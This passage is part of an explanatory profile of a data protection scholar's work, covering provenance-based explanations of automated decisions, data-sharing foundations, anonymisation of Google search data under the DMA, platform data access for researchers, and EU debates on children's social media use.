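When someone asks for an explanation, the service turns the log into a provenance record, a trace of which data and steps produced the decision. It does this by filling in templates that engineers have prepared in advance. One template, for instance, links a credit record to the organisation that provided it, and the service fills in the specific record and organisation from the log. The completed templates form a graph that connects the decision to its sources and to the people or systems responsible for each step.

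The service then searches the graph, following the links from the decision back to the relevant credit records. It puts the results into a prepared sentence, so the applicant might read that their salary and a late payment affected their credit score. A bank employee can get the same sentence with "the borrower's" in place of "your". The authors chose this older method over generative AI because a legal explanation has to be precise, and generative models sometimes produce false statements.

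The team tested the engineering phase on the credit card example and on the allocation of school places. A credit reference agency and a local education authority helped design the examples but could not share real personal data, so the team simulated the decisions.

The credit card case needed seven explanations with 34 sentences and took an estimated 29.6 person-days, or about 6.5 hours per sentence. The school case needed four explanations with 12 sentences and took 3.2 person-days, or about two hours per sentence. The credit card figure includes some of the time spent building the explanation service, which the team could reuse for the school case.

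Huynh and colleagues treat two hours as an upper limit because better tools would speed up the work. This seems optimistic for other organisations. The three engineers co-wrote the paper and knew the method well, and the team estimated their time from the dates of their first and last file changes. The figure also leaves out the legal analysis and the work of connecting the service to a real decision system.

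The team collected feedback from eight staff members at the credit agency and four in a school admissions team, who were very positive about the explanations. A rejected applicant or a disappointed parent might judge the explanations differently.

Such explanations can also show only so much about a complex model. The provenance record shows which data went into a decision and who supplied them, which is enough to reveal that a late payment on file belongs to someone else, but not how the model weighed that payment against everything else. The search collects the credit records that fed into the decision, though some may have made little difference to it. The applicant also does not learn whether the bank would have accepted them without the late payment. The authors said they were not explaining the inner workings of models, and suggested adding techniques that estimate the influence of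 each input or test what would have happened with different data.

### Data Pitch and data foundations

Sharing data between organisations adds another difficulty, because each has its own systems and legal duties. Stalla-Bourdillon worked on this in Data Pitch, an EU-funded programme that ran from 2017 to 2019. Companies and public bodies provided data they normally kept to themselves, and start-ups and other small firms used it to develop products. Each of the 47 small firms received €100,000 and six months of support.

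Her main contribution was the programme's legal guidance. In *Legal and Privacy Toolkit v1.0*, Stalla-Bourdillon and Knight (2017) explained the relevant law to participants and told them how to reduce the risk of re-identification. They applied the dynamic approach from their work on anonymous data, advising participants to reassess the risk periodically. Stalla-Bourdillon wrote the 2018 and 2019 versions with Laura Carmichael, a researcher at Southampton.

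The programme's *Data Sharing Toolkit* (2019) is a different document, written by Thuermer, Walker and Simperl, not Stalla-Bourdillon. It is a practical guide based on the programme's experience, and it refers readers to her work for data protection. The university credited the same three people in *Data-Pitch launches new 'Data Sharing Toolkit'* (2019).

She did write about the programme with them and Carmichael in an academic article, *Data protection by design* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Thuermer and colleagues, 2020). She and her co-authors turned the GDPR's principles into eight steps for organisations that want to share data, from defining the purpose to monitoring what happens afterwards. They argued that organisations should decide who is responsible for each step before choosing any technology.

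This left the question of who should oversee the sharing. Many people had proposed data trusts, but they disagreed about what one was or what legal form it should take. Stalla-Bourdillon, Carmichael and Alexsis Wintour, the founder of a firm in Jersey, proposed the data foundation as a more specific answer in a white paper. The university announced the paper in *WSI White Paper* (2020).

A foundation under the law of Jersey or Guernsey is a legal entity with a charter, a council that runs it and an independent guardian who makes sure it keeps to its purposes. In a data foundation, the council would manage the shared data, and the guardian could have the power to veto the council's decisions. If several hospitals pooled their records, for instance, the guardian could stop the council from giving a company access for a purpose outside the charter.

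Stalla-Bourdillon, Carmichael and Wintour (2021), in *Fostering trustworthy data sharing*, considered how to do this under English law. They rejected an ordinary trust because it is not a legal entity and so could not take on some of the liability of the organisations sharing data. A company limited by guarantee, a form common among charities, seemed more promising, but English law gives such companies no equivalent of the guardian. The founders would have to create the role in the company's rules, and Stalla-Bourdillon and her colleagues were not sure this would be enough. They also had not settled how to represent the people whose data the foundation held.

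The idea did lead to a more concrete proposal. *The Social Data Foundation model* (Boniface, Carmichael and colleagues, 2022), which Stalla-Bourdillon co-authored, adapted the idea to health and social care data. According to the Open Data Institute's *The Social Data Foundation*, the aim was to improve care in the Southampton area, include local people in the foundation's design and provide a model for other places.

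### Whether software can apply legal standards

The main objection to automating compliance is that many legal standards require judgment. In *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann discuss the problems of translating legal principles into software, as well as technical and moral problems, and recommend "soft" ways of implementing those principles.

Software can easily round customers' ages for the phone company's analyst, but someone has to decide whether she needs ages at all and whether it is fair to use them. The right answer may change as the project develops, while a fixed rule continues to apply the old one. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt expressed a similar worry in the title of a paper for a Cambridge workshop, "Scaling the Past and Freezing the Future", which COHUBICOL's *Code-Driven Law* (2019) announced.

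Stalla-Bourdillon accepts much of this. She told Gannon that Immuta was "only a piece of software" and could not settle whether a purpose was legitimate or whether to accept the remaining risk. In her white paper, she treated legal requirements as goals that an organisation can meet in different ways. In the 2020 article, she and her colleagues accepted that organisations could automate some decisions, but said that people remain accountable for how the automation is designed.

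She also told Gannon that applying general legal principles to new technology takes "a bit of creativity". Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists a talk she gave in February 2025, "Code Is Not Law - Law Needs Imagination", and the title suggests she still holds this view.

Her answer is convincing for large decisions, such as approving a project, where a person can look at the facts, but less so for the many small decisions that make automation attractive. The people who design a rule cannot foresee every case, and a reviewer can use an audit log to confirm that the software followed the rule but not that the rule was right.

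The experience of Data Pitch suggests that data preparation may be harder to standardise than contracts. Thuermer and colleagues found that the programme could reuse its contract templates with hardly any changes, but had to work separately with each organisation to find and prepare suitable data. Bringing an organisation into the programme could take up to a year.

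## Policy work since 2023: data access, platforms and child safety

The Brussels Privacy Hub works only on data protection and privacy. It describes its focus as legal, with contributions from computer science, economics, philosophy and sociology. It brings academics together with officials, companies and campaigners, for example at the Brussels Privacy Symposium, which it runs with the Future of Privacy Forum. The November 2023 symposium covered how the EU's newer laws on data, platforms and AI fit with the GDPR, according to the Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2023* (2023). Stalla-Bourdillon's fellow co-director, Gianclaudio Malgieri, helped lead the sessions on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. She herself has mostly approached AI through data protection law, as in her analysis of the EDPB's opinion on AI models.

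She also co-wrote two Hub working papers in 2025, according to a yearly review from the Cyber & Data Security Lab, another VUB group (*2025*, 2026). One is about EU data governance law, and the other responds to the European Commission's call for evidence on its Data Union Strategy.

### Google's search data

Google learns from every search, because it can see which results people click and how quickly they come back. Its rivals have far fewer users to learn from. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on the largest technology companies, is meant to reduce this advantage. Article 6(11) requires Google to share data on searches, results and clicks with other search engines on fair terms, and to anonymise any personal data. Under the DMA's preamble, anonymisation should not substantially degrade the data's usefulness. This is difficult because rare searches are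 both the most revealing and among the most useful to a rival.

Google's first solution shared a search only if more than 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google's compliance proposal removed 90% to 100% of unique searches and excluded AI chatbots that offer search. Hardly any rivals took the data. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* reports a complaint from the search engine DuckDuckGo that more than 99% of distinct searches were missing.

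The Commission opened proceedings against Alphabet, Google's parent company, in January 2026, and published its preliminary findings on 16 April. Under the proposed method, Google would first remove user identifiers and exact times. It would then drop any search containing a name, address or other meaningful term that fewer than 50 signed-in users had searched for in the past 13 months. It would also drop unusually long searches. In the remaining searches, it would make details such as location and device less precise until at least 50 users shared the same combination. Recipients would have to accept contractual limits and independent checks.

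The Commission allowed two weeks for comments. Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon argued in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics* (2026) that the method protected users too little while deleting too much. Pierre Lison works at the Norwegian Computing Center and David Sánchez at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Spain.

They objected mainly that the method checks each part of a record separately. Suppose a man in Namur searches for "custody lawyer deaf father twins". Each word is common, the search is short, and many people in the area use the same kind of phone, so the record passes every check. But he may be the only person who has ever typed those words together, and an employee of the receiving company who knows the family could guess who he is.

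The authors preferred k-anonymity, which Immuta's software also offered, applied to each search together with its other details. Google would release a record only if at least k people shared the same combination of details, so a random guess about who was behind it would be right at most one time in k. They also asked why the Commission had chosen a threshold of 50. The European Medicines Agency accepts a re-identification risk of 0.09 for medical data, which corresponds to a k of 11. A threshold of 11 for whole records can protect people better than a threshold of 50 for each word, so the authors could consistently call the protection too weak and the threshold too high.

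Their second objection was that the Commission's method would make the data less useful. It deletes any search that fails the checks, whereas Google could often alter the search instead. For instance, a rare search for the best climbing gym in Vienna in 2026 might become a more common one for climbing gyms in Vienna. Google would also update the list of permitted terms only once a week, so if someone became famous overnight, searches for their name would be missing until the next update.

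This part of the article is less convincing. The authors acknowledge that their approach would alter more searches than the Commission's would delete, and they report no tests of how useful the altered searches would be. The search in the climbing example loses little detail, but many rare searches would lose the detail that makes them valuable to a small search engine.

They also thought the Commission had left Google too much discretion. It had not defined the "personal data detector" Google was to use or explained exactly how to divide a search into terms, so Google could make these choices to suit itself. On this point they preferred Google's own 30-user threshold because an auditor could check it, but they saw no formal justification for the number and disliked the deletion of everything below it.

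The best reply is Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, which argues that people phrase searches in so many ways that a search may appear only once and still reveal nothing about who made it. The article takes the relative reading of the law, under which whether data is identifiable depends on contracts, security and audits as well as the data itself. It also warns that Google has an interest in raising privacy concerns to avoid helping its competitors. A Google scientist said that an internal team had re-identified users in less than two hours from data treated with the Commission's method, but Google had not published the team's methodology.

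In her earlier writing, Stalla-Bourdillon also gave weight to controls on the recipient and did not treat every unique record as personal. She is stricter in her article with Lison and Sánchez, insisting that robust anonymisation must at least remove unique records and that contracts cannot replace strong technical measures. The settings may explain the difference, since one consultancy received one set of comments in *EDPS v SRB*, whereas Google would send search records to competitors every day.

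Other specialists were divided. Lukasz Olejnik, whom Lison and colleagues quote, warned that weak anonymisation on this scale would probably allow persistent surveillance of people and places across Europe. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) thought the Commission's use of practical rules was sound and its safeguards were more detailed than any other regulator's. But it too wanted the Commission to state its privacy goals precisely, justify its choices and keep testing the results.

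The Commission's final decision, adopted on 16 July 2026, raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000. It calls this k-anonymity, but people in a group share only a location, device type and language, not a search. Google still checks the wording separately, so the decision does not seem to meet the paper's main objection, and the search from Namur could still get through.

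The Commission went further towards what they wanted on discretion. Google must submit technical information about its personal data detectors for review, and the Commission will re-examine the measures every two years. Recipients must pass an audit before they receive any data and at least once a year afterwards. Providers of AI chatbots with search functions can apply, but no recipient may use the data to train general-purpose AI models.

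The decision protects only the people who type searches. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, for example, his name can stay in the data. The search engine that receives it is then a controller for that information under the GDPR.

Google appealed in late September, citing privacy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026). It argued that the order lacked adequate safeguards and that users had neither known of the sharing nor consented to it, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). It also asked the EU court in Luxembourg to suspend the order during the appeal, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The criticism by Lison and colleagues partly supports Google's privacy argument, but their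 remedy would leave Google with less control over the data.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines. Previously, they relied largely on what companies chose to release or on technical workarounds. *Enabling Access to Online Platform Data* calls the change profound but notes that researchers must meet strict legal and technical requirements, including on security.

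Stalla-Bourdillon addressed data access in a 2026 working paper with M. Lieutaud, "Data Accessibility as a Platform Affordance", which Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists as accepted for publication. An affordance is something a design allows its users to do. The title suggests that a platform's design affects which research is possible, even when the law grants access.

*How to design data access for researchers* points out that EU law leaves platforms considerable discretion over how they provide data, and that their technical choices have significantly affected what researchers can examine. For example, a team studying dieting videos may want to know which ones a platform recommended to teenagers. If the platform supplies only view counts, the team can measure a video's popularity but not how much the platform's recommendations contributed to it.

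At a workshop described by the Open Data Institute (ODI), one researcher showed that data from the DSA's official access routes left out information visible on the platform. Asking users to donate their data gave more depth, but it was slower and less anonymous.

Some scholars object to the access right itself. *Why access rights to platform data for researchers restrict, not promote, academic freedom*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, criticises the DSA and German platform laws for allowing too narrow a range of research to use the data. On that view, better technical design would not be enough, because the law would still favour some research questions over others.

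### Whether data governance law works

The EU also wants organisations to share data voluntarily. According to the OECD, the Data Governance Act of 2022 is meant to encourage this through rules for trusted intermediaries, and it supports shared "data spaces" in fields such as health, energy and farming. For instance, a hospital and a university might exchange records through an intermediary without having to trust each other's systems.

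These laws have had limited success so far. Von Grafenstein (2026), in *Resolving the value-for-risk dilemma by data (Governance) laws and other mechanisms*, found that willingness to share data remained low despite the proven benefits and the many measures to encourage it. Stalla-Bourdillon had run into the practical difficulties of sharing data in Data Pitch, and she proposed data foundations to try to solve one of them.

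She returned to the problem with Bárbara da Rosa Lazarotto and Pablo Trigo Kramcsák in "Giving EU Data Governance Law a Second Life?", which began as a Hub working paper. The subtitle, "From Rebranding to Real-World Impact", suggests that she and her co-authors judge the law by whether organisations share more data, and doubt a new name or structure will be enough.

The EU is already rewriting these rules through the Digital Omnibus, which would reduce the five laws that now govern data to two, the GDPR and the Data Act. In its negotiating text, the Council of the EU says this would cut unnecessary administrative costs and make more data available to competitive businesses.

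EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026) objects that the EU is reopening the rules before it has tested them. Five overlapping laws may well deter a company from sharing data, but repeated revision also gives it a reason to wait. Merging the laws would not by itself help companies find and prepare data.

### Children and social media

The DSA requires online platforms to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security for children. Several governments want to go further and keep younger teenagers off social media. Australia has introduced a minimum age, and on 26 January 2026 the French National Assembly passed a bill at first reading to bar children under 15 from social media. France was on course to become the first EU country with such a ban, according to the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Protection des mineurs en ligne par le contrôle de l'âge*.

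The French Senate's committee accepted that many studies had found harm from some social networks and that children were especially vulnerable. The Senate's report says the committee still saw a risk in a blanket ban. The Senate then rewrote the bill. *Jeunes et réseaux sociaux* (2026), by the French human rights league LDH, also questioned whether a ban was the right answer to such a complex problem.

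On 16 April, Stalla-Bourdillon took part in the second of three meetings of the European Commission's special panel on child safety online. Her university records her as a member, but the panel had no permanent membership. The Commission's *Special panel on child safety online* lists her among the 28 participants in that meeting, but not in the other two. The group included doctors, youth representatives and children's rights advocates. They discussed existing EU rules and Australia's minimum age, according to the Commission's *Second meeting of Special Panel to advise President von der Leyen* (2026).

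The day before the meeting, the Commission had presented an app for checking ages online. Any ban requires platforms to check the age of adults as well as children, which could mean collecting identity documents from almost everyone. The app uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that can show someone is old enough without revealing their name or date of birth. This would greatly reduce the loss of privacy from a ban, but it would still be unclear whether excluding younger teenagers does them more good than harm.

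Two days after the meeting, Stalla-Bourdillon and O. Blazy published an article on the French news site Mediapart titled, in translation, "Goldilocks and the three effects of banning access to social networks". The reference to Goldilocks, who rejects whatever is too hot or too cold, may mean they were looking for a measure that is neither too weak nor too strong. It is unclear from the title whether they supported a ban.

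The panel's co-chairs, Maria Melchior and Jörg Fegert, presented its report in July. The panel had considered a common EU age limit combined with protections adapted to age and risk, along with education and the duties of technology companies. This is more graduated than a single cut-off at 15 and seems closer to the Goldilocks idea, but the co-chairs' recommendations are not evidence of Stalla-Bourdillon's views.

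The Commission has since proposed the EU KIDS Act, which it says builds on the panel's work. The Mediapart article appeared almost three months before the report, so it was a response to the debate about bans rather than to the report or the proposal.
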